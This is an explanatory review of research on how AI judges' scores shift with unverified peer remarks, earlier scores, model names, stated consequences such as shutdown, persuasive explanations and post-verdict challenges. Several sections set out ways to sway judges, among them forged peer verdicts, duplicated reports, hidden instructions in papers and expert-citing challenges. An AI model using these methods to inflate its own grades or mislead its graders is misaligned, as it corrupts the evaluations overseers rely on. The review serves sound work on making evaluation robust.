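# How Unverified Claims and Outside Remarks Distort the Scores of AI Judges

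## How AI judges score, and what counts as contamination

An AI judge is a language model that scores a piece of work or chooses the better of two. The work usually comes from another language model and can be an answer to a question, a summary, a computer program or a legal opinion. Researchers call this practice "LLM-as-a-judge". LLM stands for large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude. Developers use these scores to rank models, decide which model to release, and train new models.

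An AI judge's score depends on the work and on anything else in the text the judge receives. In many systems, that text includes unchecked remarks by other models, which can change the score even when the work stays the same. Most research on this effect consists of preprints from 2025 and 2026, often on small models or models that newer ones have since replaced.

### What a judge receives and returns

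A judge usually has no information about the case beyond its prompt, the text that the system sends it. In Inspect, the testing framework of the UK government's AI Security Institute, that prompt has four slots: the question, the answer under test, the criterion and the instructions. The criterion may be a single line or a long rubric that describes what earns each score. A prompt in *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (2026) follows the usual sequence, in which the judge reads an instruction, a response and a rubric, writes feedback on the response, and then gives a whole-number score from 0 to 4.

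*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the common formats. In pointwise scoring, the judge rates one response by itself, say from 1 to 10. In pairwise comparison, it gets two responses and picks the better one. In reference-guided scoring, the system also gives the judge a reference answer, presented as correct, to score the work against. Researchers have studied the pairwise format a good deal, but RAND's *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* points out that it is of limited use when there is no second response or the user needs a finer scale.

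Rubrics differ a lot in how much they require judges to do. In *The Judge is Part of the Experiment*, Guerra, Qu and Hu (2026) had judges rate truthfulness from 1 (a clear falsehood) through 3 (a mix of correct and incorrect content) to 5 (fully truthful), and told them to ignore style, length and tone. In *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025) had judges compare two answers on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, briefly justify each comparison, and then choose one of five verdicts ranging from "A is much better" to "B is much better". In *BenGER* (2026), a test of legal reasoning in German law, the judge sees the task, a reference solution and the candidate's solution, in that order, and is not told who or what wrote the candidate's solution. The judge gives a score out of 100, which is converted to the 18-point scale of the German state examination.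 The pass mark is 50 out of 100.

*Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) formally defines a judge as a function that takes one or more samples of work and an "evaluation context" and returns a score, label, ranking, preference or written reason. The context can hold instructions, criteria, examples and the history of an interaction, which can include other models' remarks.

AI judges are useful because open-ended answers rarely match an answer key word for word, and human judges are slow and expensive. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025), 20 graduate-level researchers compared pairs of answers, taking an average of 7.3 minutes per easy pair and 10.4 per hard pair. People also disagree with each other. The same paper cites agreement rates between annotators of 66% and 63% on two well-known datasets. AI judges cost far less, and Guerra and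 colleagues note that in some settings their scores come close to human preferences. So judges now supply the reward in training and pick the best of several draft answers. The AAAI 2026 conference also added an AI judge to its reviewers of scientific papers, with what Feuer and colleagues call mixed results.

### Panels, debates and chains

A panel combines the verdicts of several judges on the same item. In the simplest panels, the judges exchange no text. Microsoft's *Grader*, a tool for panels, has each model give one independent verdict and then takes the mean or the majority. Inspect uses a stricter majority rule, described in UK AISI's *Model Grading*. A grade wins only if more than half of the panel returns it, and a judge whose output contains no readable grade still counts toward the panel's size. If one of three judges returns no readable grade, the other two must agree or the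 item gets no score.

Other designs let judges read each other's output. In a debate, several models answer the same question, read one another's responses and then answer again, since one may have noticed what the others missed. In a chain, which is simpler, the output of one model becomes part of the next model's prompt. A first model might summarise a long answer, a second comment on the summary, and a third give the score after reading both texts. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (Bara, 2026) describes how easily such systems make one source look like several. One document can go to several models at once, and a single report can return as a summary, a translation and a critique that look unrelated.

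A judge's peer context is anything the judge can see that other models said about the question or the work. Some of it may be sound, but much of it consists of unverified claims, which are statements about the work that neither the judge nor the system has checked against evidence.

### A comparison that holds the work fixed

Suppose an answer scores 4 before a debate and 2 after it. The answer may have become worse because the model that wrote it gave in to bad arguments, or the judge may have reacted to the debate. We can't tell which from the two scores alone.

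The experiment by Guerra and colleagues separates changes in the answers from changes in how the judge scores them. A model answered a question, read statements from six peers with invented names, and answered again. The statements changed the answers. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common false beliefs, a separate classifier estimated the probability that the final answer supported a particular wrong claim. The average rose from 14.2% with no peers to 32.6% when all six peers backed that claim. The same judge then scored each final answer twice. In blind scoring it saw only the question and the answer, and in informed scoring it also saw the six statements. Because the answer was identical, any systematic difference in scores had to come from the judge. The scores did differ, but the direction depended on which model was judging. Mistral-7B tended to rate answers higher when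 the peers were all correct and lower when they were all wrong, while GPT-4o, GPT-5.4-mini and two others did the reverse.

Contamination is the part of a change in a judge's score that an input causes but does not justify, while the work stays the same. If an input justifies a small change but causes a large one, the excess is contamination. Comparing the blind and informed scores shows whether the input changed the score, but not whether the change was justified. To determine that, the experimenter needs separate information about how strong the input was as evidence.

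The word "contamination" has an older use in AI testing. Benchmark contamination means that a model's training data included the test questions, often with their answers. The model then gives better answers than it otherwise would, and a judge that scores them highly has made no mistake. Hiding other models' remarks from the judge would not help, because the problem is in the answers themselves.

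Scores also vary by chance. A language model normally picks each word at random from a range of likely ones, so a judge can give the same answer different scores even when the prompt is identical. For this reason, *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* collected 30 scores from each judge for each of 1,000 responses, and *BenGER* ran its main judge three times. *BenGER* also brought in five other judges as a separate check. A verdict that flips after a remark is weak evidence of contamination by itself, so the test is whether verdicts flip more often after the remark than between two blind runs. Setting the randomness to zero, as Guerra and colleagues did for the models they ran themselves, removes most of this variation.

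Judges also have standing biases, such as a preference for long answers, for whichever answer comes first, or for text they wrote themselves. Feng and colleagues swapped the order of two answers in 1,120 pairs and found that Llama3-8B-Instruct failed to reverse its verdict in 76.2% of them, and Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite in 25.3%. Part of that is chance. Feuer and colleagues checked whether a judge's overall verdict followed from its own marks on the five criteria. The marks left 26.2% of the variation in verdicts unexplained for GPT-4o-mini, and about 90% for DeepSeek-R1-32B without explicit reasoning. These are serious faults, arguably worse than contamination in some systems, but they affect both blind and informed scoring, so comparing the two mostly cancels them. They don't cancel entirely, because a remark also makes the prompt longer, and length alone can affect a judge.

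### When a judge should change its score

Probability theory can define what counts as a good reason in the second part of the definition. Suppose a judge gives an answer a 70% chance of being correct, and a peer, another model that has examined the same answer, calls it wrong. Suppose also that the peer recognises 80% of correct answers as correct and 80% of wrong answers as wrong.

This peer calls the answer wrong with probability 0.2 if it is correct and 0.8 if it is wrong, so the remark is four times as likely when the answer is wrong. By Bayes' rule, the judge divides its starting odds of 7 to 3 in favour of the answer by four. The new odds are 7 to 12, which means the chance that the answer is correct falls to 7 in 19, or about 37%. If a second peer with the same record independently calls the answer wrong too, the odds fall to 7 to 48 and the chance to about 13%.

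Now suppose the second peer just repeated the first peer's verdict. It would have done so whether the answer was correct or not, so its remark leaves the odds at 7 to 12. A peer that guesses at random or calls every answer wrong also leaves the odds unchanged, because its remark is equally likely whether the answer is correct or not. Accuracy alone is therefore not enough to decide how much weight to give a remark, since a peer that calls every answer wrong is right 80% of the time on a test where 80% of the answers are wrong.

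Real peers often fall somewhere between these cases. If the second peer copies half the time and otherwise judges independently, the judge should end up at 28% after both remarks. If the judge hears from only one peer, who is equally likely to be a guesser or an expert who is right 80% of the time, it should end up at 56%.

| What the judge hears | What stands behind it | Chance that the answer is correct |
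|---|---|---|
| Nothing | | 70% |
| "Wrong" | A peer that guesses | 70% |
| "Wrong" | Expert or guesser, equally likely | 56% |
| "Wrong" | A peer that is right 80% of the time | 37% |
| "Wrong", "wrong" | The same peer and a copyist | 37% |
| "Wrong", "wrong" | The same peer and one that copies half the time | 28% |
| "Wrong", "wrong" | Two independent peers, each right 80% of the time | 13% |

All of this assumes that the peers' mistakes are also independent of the judge's. Two instances of the same model tend to make mistakes on the same items, so even an honest second reading by the same model is worth less than the table suggests.

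### Why the judge usually cannot tell

In the table, one remark justifies anything from 37% to 70%, and two remarks justify anything from 13% to 37%, even though the text in the prompt can be the same in every case.

Bara proves this as a theorem. Take a yes-or-no question with even odds and two reports, each 70% reliable, that both answer yes. The chance that yes is correct is 0.70 if the second report is a copy of the first, and about 0.845 if it is independent. A rule that uses only the reports must give the same answer in both cases, so it is off by at least 0.072 in at least one of them, even if it is given the exact reliability of each report. Similarly, in the example above, a judge that answers 25%, halfway between 37% and 13%, is off by 12 percentage points whichever figure is correct.

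Bara does not deny that wording can be a clue to how many separate sources a set of reports has, but it is a poor one. In his experiment, a program estimated the number of sources by grouping similar reports. Changing how the reports were written shifted the estimate by 1.4 groups on average, while a fourfold change in the true number of sources shifted it by 0.04.

A better test is how the reports came about. Under the instructions in *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026), two sources are independent only if each rests on its own act of gathering evidence, such as a separate interview, measurement or dataset. A paraphrase does not qualify, and a summary such as "multiple outlets report" is counted under whatever it summarises. The test is sensible, but a judge can apply it only if the prompt includes how each report came about,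 and a line such as "another reviewer found this answer incorrect" doesn't provide that information.

Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, gave four judges 80 false claims about invented people, so the judges could rely only on the news reports in the prompt. Without a report, no judge accepted more than 1% of the claims. With one report, Llama 3.2, a small model, accepted 6%, and the larger phi4 accepted 21%. When the same report appeared three times under the names of three different outlets, acceptance rose to 71% for Llama and 90% for phi4. Word-for-word repetition is about as clear a sign of copying as a text can contain, so this was an easy test, and both models failed it. Much of the effect came from the apparent number of sources. When all three copies carried the name of one outlet, Llama accepted none of the claims and phi4 accepted 62%.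 The effect was harder to measure in the two Gemini models. Gemini 2.5 Flash already accepted 93% of the claims with one report, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's rise from 64% to 76% was not statistically significant.

More copies did not always strengthen the effect. Ten copies persuaded Llama less often (44%) than three did. Llama's acceptance also dropped, to 40%, when the experimenters padded three copies with seven reports about other matters, so the length of the prompt may be enough to explain the decline. Length alone doesn't explain phi4's decline, because its acceptance stayed at 93% with the padding but fell to 50% with ten copies.

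Telling the judge that the reports shared a source did not reliably fix this. Metales and colleagues added a note that all three were reprints of one wire story and counted as one source. Llama stayed at 74% and phi4 at 82%, neither a significant change, and Flash came down to 79%. Pro accepted nothing, which was an overcorrection, because it had accepted 64% of the claims after a single report and three copies from one source should count for as much as one report. (The gap is smaller when "unsure" is a permitted answer: Pro was unsure about 89% of the claims after one report, and about all of them with the note.) *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (2026) found a related failure in medicine, where several papers may come out of one clinical trial. Models gave such papers too much credit as separate evidence, and being able to recognise the common trial did not prevent this, although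 the two tasks ran in separate calls to the model. Labels may do little in panels too. In *Forged Peer Judgments Mislead Multimodal LLM Judge Panels*, Shu (2026) presented a judge's own earlier statement as a peer's, and the judge overturned correct verdicts at nearly the same rate.

Telling a judge to count each source once can also make its answers worse. In *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) built puzzles with exactly calculable answers. Two sources issue three reports each, and every report is 65% reliable. When one source's three reports agree, they should count as one independent report if they are pure copies and as three if they err independently. At correlations of 0.6 and 0.3, they should count as 1.27 and 1.70 reports. In the puzzles with independent errors, claude-opus-5-5 and gpt-6.1-sol followed an instruction to count only each source's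 first report in all 744 cases, and ended up further from the right answer than without it. For claude-haiku-5-5, the instruction hurt when the reports erred independently and helped when they were copies. So a judge that follows a rule about sources perfectly can still change its answer by the wrong amount if the rule's writer misjudged how much the reports depend on each other.

### Is all context contamination?

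The definition of contamination excludes changes in the score for which the judge has a good reason, and some additions to the prompt supply excellent reasons. So even though remarks are hard to weigh, a score can be clean when the judge has seen more than the question and the work.

A verified reference answer is the clearest case of information that should affect a judge's score, because it bears directly on whether the work is correct and somebody has checked it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends one for factual tasks where the judge's own knowledge may be unreliable. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) adds that it gives the judge a target and discourages it from favoring length and irrelevant detail. Withholding the reference answer can make scores less accurate. Guerra and colleagues found that judges gave high ratings to answers known to be correct 73.3%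 of the time without it and 97.5% of the time with it.

Guerra and colleagues compare blind scoring to medicine. In many clinical trials, the people who assess a patient do not know which treatment the patient received, because their expectations could bias the assessment. They still examine the patient and read the test results. Blinding removes information that would sway them without helping them assess the patient. Similarly, a system can withhold other models' opinions from a judge and still give it the answer key.

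Some remarks by peers should count as evidence too. A remark like "The third line divides by zero" gives the judge something specific to check, unlike "This is wrong," which it would have to take on the peer's word. If the judge checks the line and finds the error, its lower score rests on the work itself. Whether a given judge does check, or just lowers the score because something sounded like an error, has to be tested. Even a bare verdict can be good evidence when the system has measured the peer's accuracy on similar items and knows that the peer worked alone. But then the system can do the table's arithmetic itself, and the judge doesn't need to see the remark.

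A reference answer that a model wrote and nobody checked is also an unverified claim, even though the judge is instructed to trust it. Earlier work by Krumdick and colleagues, which Feuer and colleagues cite, showed that the quality of the reference affects how well a judge performs.

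## Remarks that say nothing about quality

Unlike an unverified reference answer, much of the other text in a judge's prompt contains no claim about the question. It may record an earlier score, explain what the verdict is for, name the model that wrote the work, or be left over from the judge's previous task. If such text carries no information about the work, any change it causes in the score is contamination, so there is no need to calculate how large a change it justified.

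### Earlier scores

In many systems, a model revises its answer until a judge passes it, and the prompt for each new round can include the score from the previous round. Research in psychology suggests that the earlier score could influence the next one. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to estimate what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations, just after a wheel of fortune had stopped at 10 or 65. The estimates were 25% after the 10 and 45% after the 65. Psychologists call this effect "anchoring", because people's estimates move toward a number they have already seen.

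Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, looked for the same pull in AI judges. They had GPT-5.2 write 20 texts of middling quality, five each in summarization, code review, creative writing and factual question answering. Eight judges scored every text from 0 to 5, with a pass mark of 4, under three conditions:

- The judge saw only the task, the text and the rubric.
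- The prompt also described the text as a revision.
- The prompt described the text as a revision and added an attempt number and an earlier score.

The earlier score was a random number between 0 and 3.99 that the prompt presented as genuine. It was always below the pass mark because a text that had passed would not come back for another round. The experimenters requested 100 scores for each combination of judge, text, condition and randomness setting. Of the 192,000 replies requested, 185,271 contained a usable score. The table compares the third condition with the first.

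| Judge | Change in average score | Change in share of texts passed (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude-4.5-Sonnet | −0.71 | −22.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.41 | −14.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.27 | −4.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.25 | −3.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.23 | −8.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | −0.07 | −5.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −0.03 | +0.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.01 | +4.2 |

Scores fell for every judge, although the drop for Llama-3.1-8B is too small to distinguish from zero. Capability doesn't seem to protect a judge, since Claude-4.5-Sonnet and GPT-4.1 had the two largest drops. The estimate for Claude is rough, with a 95% interval from −1.14 to −0.25. The drop also varied by kind of text, averaging only 0.05 for code review and about 0.3 for the other three kinds.

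The earlier score did not cause all of this, because the third condition also added the attempt number and the word "revision". On one piece of creative writing, GPT-4.1's scores averaged 5.00 with no note, 4.80 when the note only called the text a revision, and 4.36 with the full note. So nearly a third of the drop came with the word "revision" alone. Every earlier score was a failing one, so the experiment can't show whether a high earlier score would raise the next one.

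Kapetanovic and colleagues also tested GPT-4.1 on 441 real messages from a system that checks marketing campaigns for prohibited content. People had sorted each message into one of three classes, and an older classifier had misclassified 222 of them. GPT-4.1 corrected 21.6% of those errors when it saw no label, but only 11.3% when the prompt included the classifier's wrong label. For the other 219 messages, the experimenters made up a wrong label. GPT-4.1 had judged 167 of these messages correctly without a label, and it switched to the made-up label on 17 of those 167.

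A warning to disregard the earlier score prevented the average loss of accuracy on those 219 messages, but on the one summary where the experimenters tried it, the score dropped as much as before.

### What the verdict will lead to

A judge's prompt may also describe what will happen to the model under test. Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Context Over Content*, collected 1,520 responses and kept them unchanged. The responses were clearly safe, subtly harmful or misleading, openly harmful, or refusals. Three judges labelled each response safe or unsafe, either with a neutral prompt or with one of three added remarks. The first remark was that low-scoring models would be retrained, the second that they would be shut down permanently, and the third that high-scoring models would be deployed to millions of users.

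The judges became more lenient on average. Gupta and colleagues report that the share of responses labelled unsafe fell by 2.2 to 3.5 percentage points, depending on the judge and the remark, across two prompt sets, HarmBench and WildGuard. Their detailed results for the same prompts imply smaller average drops of 0.3 to 2.6 points. The judges became more lenient in 46 of the 72 combinations of judge, remark, prompt set and type of response, became stricter in 16 and did not change in 10.

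Verdicts on the subtly harmful responses usually shifted most. On those from HarmBench, DeepSeek-R1-32B's share of unsafe verdicts fell from 33.1% to 23.3%, the largest drop in either prompt set, under the remark about deployment to millions of users. Gupta and colleagues had expected this remark to make judges stricter. They suggest that any mention of high stakes makes a judge avoid conflict. That may be so, but on WildGuard the same remark made the same judge slightly stricter for all four types of response. The experiment also did not test adding a neutral sentence of similar length, so the mention of consequences may not have caused all of the shift. I would conclude that such remarks can shift a judge's verdicts by a few points on borderline cases, and not much more.

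### The name on the work

Many systems record the name of the model that produced a piece of work, and the judge may see it. *Context Over Content* left names out, but other experiments have changed the name without changing the text. In *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (2025), ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini scored their own and one another's texts under true and false names. Claude's text scored 60% overall under its true name and 18% under the name Gemini. Gemini gave its own text 11% under its true name and 51% under the name Claude.

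Names also affect newer judges, though not all in the same way. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro raised its average score by 0.30 when a label presented the text as its own and lowered it by 0.34 when the label named another model. GPT-5.5 also lowered its score by 0.34 for another model's name, but did not raise it for its own. In a further test with research proposals, the name on the label changed the ratings, while the proposal's real author made no significant difference.

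A small code-review experiment from 2026 suggests that judges do not share a common ranking of names. Three judges saw the same Python programs, half of them with a planted bug, and chose whether to merge the code at once or test it first. Only the tag naming the submitting model changed. With gpt-oss-120b, every family of names made an immediate merge less likely, and the label "an external assistant", which carries no reputation, had the largest effect. Qwen3.6-27B was most likely to merge code attributed to Anthropic's models and least likely to merge code attributed to its own family. An invented name raised Qwen's probability of merging by 0.08 when the instructions were in English but lowered it by 0.02 when they were in Polish. The experiment used only 63 pairs of programs, and all three judges ran without step-by-step reasoning, so the exact figures may not carry over to other settings.

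Labels that call the author an expert or a human can move scores too, which matters for whether judges admit what influenced them.

### Earlier work in the same conversation

To save money, developers often run many items through one conversation, so the judge can still see its earlier work. Mazaheri and Mazaheri (2026), in *Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency*, tested how a finished task affects the next verdict. Their judges checked mathematics solutions that people had verified as correct, so any reported error was a false alarm. In some runs, the conversation already contained an exchange in which the judge had checked and repaired a different solution. In the control runs, it contained an equally long exchange about something else.

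The earlier repair reduced false alarms by 2.8 to 11.5 percentage points across all three judges and all five wordings of the request. To find out whether the judges had become more accurate or just more lenient, the experimenters also gave them 929 faulty solutions. The judges caught slightly fewer faults than in runs without the earlier exchange (Ministral-3-14B went from 96.9% to 95.7%, for example). They had become more reluctant to report errors, but not detectably better at telling good solutions from bad ones.

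The leniency did some good in this case because the judges had been reporting too many errors. Ministral had raised false alarms on 69% of correct solutions, and when one of the experimenters checked 50 of these alarms by hand, 41 were plainly wrong. The same shift would worsen a judge that already misses too many errors. Not every judge becomes more lenient. Mazaheri and Mazaheri had excluded two Gemma models because explicit requests to be strict or lenient did not affect them, and for one of these models, false alarms rose by 1.6 points after a repair.

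Earlier verdicts in a conversation can influence a judge's next one. In *AMEL*, Temkit (2026) gave 12 models yes-or-no questions about code, forum comments and meals, after a run of earlier questions that had been answered mostly "yes" or mostly "no". This history shifted the next answer toward the majority by about five percentage points on average. Five earlier answers had as much effect as fifty, and the effect was about twice as large on questions where the model was uncertain without any history. A history of mostly "no" answers had a larger effect than a history of mostly "yes" answers.

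Ministral did not follow that pattern, which predicts that a judge becomes stricter after finding an error. Its false alarm rate was 4 to 6 points lower after an exchange about a faulty solution than after one about a correct solution. The other two judges showed no consistent difference. So it's hard to predict whether leftover text will make a judge stricter or more lenient without testing that judge on that kind of task.

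Some developers put many items into a single prompt. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Judged in Company*, had five small models judge 2,000 items per task in random batches of 25, then shuffled the items into new batches. On harmful comments and short student answers, 11% to 22% of the decisions changed. Renaming the items or rewording the instructions changed far fewer. Qwen3-4B graded one student answer, which a human had marked correct, as "correct" when the answer was alone in the prompt, "partial" in two batches and "correct" in a third. Larger models, with 14 to 32 billion parameters, changed 6% to 15% of their decisions.

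### Comparing the effects

These figures don't all measure the same thing. Gupta and colleagues and Mazaheri and Mazaheri report net shifts, in which changes toward stricter and more lenient verdicts cancel out, whereas Xie and Alanwar count every changed decision. In Xie and Alanwar's experiment, many individual decisions changed between judging items singly and in batches, but a standard measure of agreement with human labels moved by no more than 0.033, so a developer who looked only at overall accuracy would have missed the problem.

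The same caution applies to an encouraging result in *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026), where completely irrelevant text barely changed the overall performance of most safety judges. This is good evidence that such text did not make the judges worse on average, but weaker evidence that each response kept its verdict.

Small changes in scores can also change many decisions, because some items always lie close to the pass mark. Xie and Alanwar calculate this effect for normally distributed scores. Let D be the share of the variation in scores that comes from the context rather than the items. If half of the items pass, the share of decisions that differ between two contexts is arccos(1 − D)/π. When the context contributes 1% of the variation, 4.5% of decisions differ, and when it contributes 10%, 14.4% differ. On an easier task, rating reviews as good or bad, fewer items were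 borderline and only 2.9% to 3.9% of decisions changed.

*This is an Excellent Paper* (Wanjura, Shapiro and colleagues at the Wharton School, 2026) reports about 40,000 gradings of papers, in which most frontier models largely resisted instructions to the judge hidden in the text. Gemini 3 Pro was a partial exception, and the older and smaller GPT-4o mini inflated scores by nearly 20 percentage points. Resistance to instructions may not extend to ordinary-looking notes. Claude Opus 4.5 resisted the hidden instructions, but Claude-4.5-Sonnet, from the same generation, had the largest drop when given a random earlier score.

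### When an "irrelevant" remark is relevant

The experimenters deliberately made these inputs uninformative by drawing scores at random or swapping names. In ordinary use, some inputs of this kind do carry information.

A remark about consequences comes closest to being irrelevant, because what happens to a model does not make its answer any safer. If a false alarm would shut down a good model, it does make sense to demand stronger evidence before acting. But the judge's task was only to say whether the response was safe, and the need for stronger evidence is a reason to change the threshold for shutting a model down, which the system's designers can set openly.

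If one model's programs usually work and another's usually fail, the model's name is evidence about whether its next program will work. But using the name would defeat the purpose of many tests. A judge that gives higher scores to models with good reputations will tend to confirm those reputations, and a new model that writes better code will not get full credit for it. The judges in the code-review experiment also ranked the names differently, so their rankings can't all have been right.

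Earlier scores are the hardest case. Suppose a judge would give a text 4.5 on its own, and an earlier judge gave the same text 3.5. If both are equally accurate and make independent errors, the best estimate is the average, 4.0. If the earlier judge's errors are typically twice as large, its score should get one fifth of the weight, and the best estimate is 4.3. If the text has been revised since, the earlier score should get even less weight, because it describes a different draft. A random score should get no weight, but Kapetanovic and colleagues did not tell the judges that the scores were random.

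GPT-4.1's behaviour looks a lot like this kind of averaging. On the summary used to test the warning, it gave 4.25 without a note, and each extra point in the earlier score raised its new score by about 0.27. A judge that gave the earlier score 27% of the weight would have averaged 3.77 across the earlier scores shown, and GPT-4.1 averaged 3.82. On the creative writing piece, its score began with a 4 whether the earlier score was 1.0 or 3.9. Kapetanovic and colleagues take this as a sign that the presence of an earlier score matters more than its size. But a judge that started at 5 and gave the earlier score a quarter of the weight would also give scores between 4.0 and 4.7, so the first digit is consistent with both explanations.

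The marketing messages show how much the effect of an earlier verdict depends on its source. The old classifier was right on 219 of the 441 messages, but the experiment gave GPT-4.1 only wrong labels. When shown the classifier's real errors, GPT-4.1 corrected 23 fewer of them than it did without labels. Without labels, it misjudged 52 of the messages that the classifier had got right. If the classifier's correct labels had corrected more than 23 of those 52 errors without causing new ones, showing GPT-4.1 all of the real labels would have made it more accurate overall.

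## Unverified claims that an answer is right or wrong

The old classifier's labels gave GPT-4.1 a verdict on each message without reasons. Other claims about the work include reasons, but those reasons are also unverified claims if nobody has checked them. For example, models usually explain their answers, and in some systems another model can dispute a judge's verdict and prompt the judge to reconsider.

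### An explanation attached to the answer

Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, tested 14 judges that can read images as well as text. Their 180 questions covered medical images, charts, and pictures that tend to make models report things that aren't there. GPT-5.4 mini answered all of them, 84 correctly and 96 incorrectly. Each judge saw the image, the question and the answer, but no reference answer, and chose one of four verdicts from "definitely incorrect" to "definitely correct". There were four main conditions:

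- The answer came with no explanation.
- It came with a plain justification that GPT-5.4 mini wrote afterwards.
- It came with the step-by-step reasoning that GPT-5.4 mini had written along with the answer.
- It came with a persuasive argument, which was a rewrite of that reasoning using one of 41 techniques such as flattery, threats or expert endorsement.

The experiment also included two controls. One was an empty explanation, a few generic sentences about "key visual elements" that mentioned nothing in the image. The other was the reasoning for a different question. The table gives averages over the 14 judges and counts both "incorrect" verdicts as rejections.

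| What came with the answer | Wrong answers rejected | Correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 42.4% | 23.3% |
| Plain justification | 29.7% | 12.6% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 28.6% | 11.7% |
| Persuasive argument | 29.9% | 12.6% |
| Empty explanation | 45.5% | 25.1% |
| Reasoning for a different question | 74.5% | 54.0% |

Judges rejected wrong answers 12.5 to 13.8 percentage points less often when they saw an explanation that supported the answer. They rejected wrong answers slightly more often with the empty explanation, so neither extra text alone nor chance accounts for the drop. When a judge had called a wrong answer "definitely incorrect" without an explanation, it accepted the same answer 36% to 39% of the time with a supporting explanation, but only 10% of the time with the empty one.

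Deliberate persuasion worked no better than a plain justification. Three models rated how much rhetoric each of the 41 techniques added, and the ratings did not correlate with the increase in wrong answers the judges accepted. So an honest model that clearly justifies a wrong answer can mislead a judge about as much as a model that is trying to.

When shown an explanation, the eight open models, whose weights anyone can download, rejected wrong answers about 20 percentage points less often. Four of the six proprietary models rejected them 4 to 13 points less often. The open models were all fairly small, with 2 to 32 billion parameters, so their size may explain the difference. The other two proprietary models rejected more wrong answers with an explanation. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rejection rate rose from 61.5% to between 63.5% and 67.7%, and GPT-5.6 Luna's rose from 28.1% to between 34.4% and 39.3%.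 But the empty explanation also raised their rates, to 69.8% and 35.4%, so much of the increase probably came from having any extra text at all. On a separate set of questions about objects in photographs, explanations did make Luna more accepting.

The questions were hard for these judges, which rejected fewer than half of the wrong answers even without an explanation. Cai and colleagues therefore added 70 easier questions, which the judges answered correctly 93% of the time, and had GPT-5.4 mini write deliberately wrong answers to them. Persuasive arguments still lowered the rejection rate for these wrong answers from 84% to about 77%, a smaller drop than on the harder questions.

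The main experiment also ran the proprietary judges with as little built-in reasoning as their settings allowed. But explanations still raised the ratings of wrong answers when the experimenters asked judges to reason before giving a verdict. The effect grew when they merged the answer and explanation into one text, which is how most chatbots reply. Explanations then raised the average rating of wrong answers by 0.20 to 0.23 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with about 0.14 in the main experiment.

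### A lower bar or worse discrimination

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people detect faint signals, distinguishes two ways a judge can come to accept more wrong answers. Suppose the judge accepts an answer when its impression of that answer is good enough. Correct answers tend to make a better impression, but some wrong answers make a better impression than some correct ones. If the judge lowers its standard, it accepts more wrong answers and more correct ones. If wrong and correct answers start to make more similar impressions, the judge gets worse at telling them apart, so it accepts more wrong answers and rejects more correct ones.

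Both quantities can be calculated from the two rejection rates:

separation = z(wrong answers rejected) − z(correct answers rejected)

bar = ½ × [z(wrong answers rejected) + z(correct answers rejected)]

Here z converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 16% becomes about −1. With the averages in the table, a plain justification lowers the bar from −0.46 to −0.84 but barely changes the separation, from 0.54 to 0.61.

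Cai and colleagues did this calculation for each judge separately. The three kinds of supporting explanation lowered the bar by 0.39 to 0.45 on average, and it fell for 12 of the 14 judges. The separation rose by 0.04 to 0.09, which is too little to distinguish from no change. So the judges became more willing to accept any answer, without clearly getting worse at telling right from wrong. A moderate change in separation is still possible, however. For the plain justification, the 95% interval for the change ran from −0.16 to +0.26, which is wide given that the judges' separation started at only about 0.5.

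Overall accuracy can change little even when judges become more lenient. It fell by less than two points on average, from 58.3% to between 56.4% and 56.7%, because the judges also accepted more correct answers. Gemma 3-27B's accuracy rose, although it caught fewer wrong answers. The effect on accuracy depends on the share of answers that are correct. With the average rates in the table, a plain justification would raise a judge's accuracy from 73% to 82% if nine in ten answers were correct, and lower it from 46% to 35% if nine in ten were wrong. A developer who tests a judge mainly on correct answers could therefore conclude that justifications help it, and then use it to grade a weak model whose mistakes it will mostly accept.

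The mere presence of a plausible explanation gave the judges no good reason to accept more answers, because GPT-5.4 mini wrote an explanation for every answer, right or wrong. The content of an explanation can be useful evidence, since a judge can compare it with the image. But if the judges had been checking those details, they should have become better at separating right answers from wrong ones. They also accepted too many answers to begin with. Only 47% of all answers were correct, but the judges accepted about 66% of all answers without an explanation and 78% with a plain justification. By the definition used here, most of that increase is contamination.

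The judges did take the images into account, since separation fell in 40 of 44 combinations of judge and condition when the experimenters replaced the images with blanks. But visual material can also mislead a judge. In the photograph questions, judges rejected 73% of wrong answers when there was no explanation or box. An explanation lowered that rate, and adding a red box around the object named in the answer lowered it by another 7 points, to 50%, although the box showed only where the object was, not whether it was the right one.

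### Challenges after the verdict

An unverified claim can sway a judge that has already given its verdict. In *Stability vs. Manipulability*, Dutta and Moharir (2026) had GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini choose the better of two chatbot responses to each of 100 prompts. The researchers then challenged every choice by expressing doubt, claiming that outside experts disagreed, or arguing for the other response. The judges changed 49% of their verdicts overall, and 74% when the challenge cited experts. Only 2 of 200 verdicts changed when the researchers repeated the original prompt, and none changed after a neutral request to reconsider. Consistency across repeated runs therefore does not show that a judge will keep its verdict when someone disputes it.

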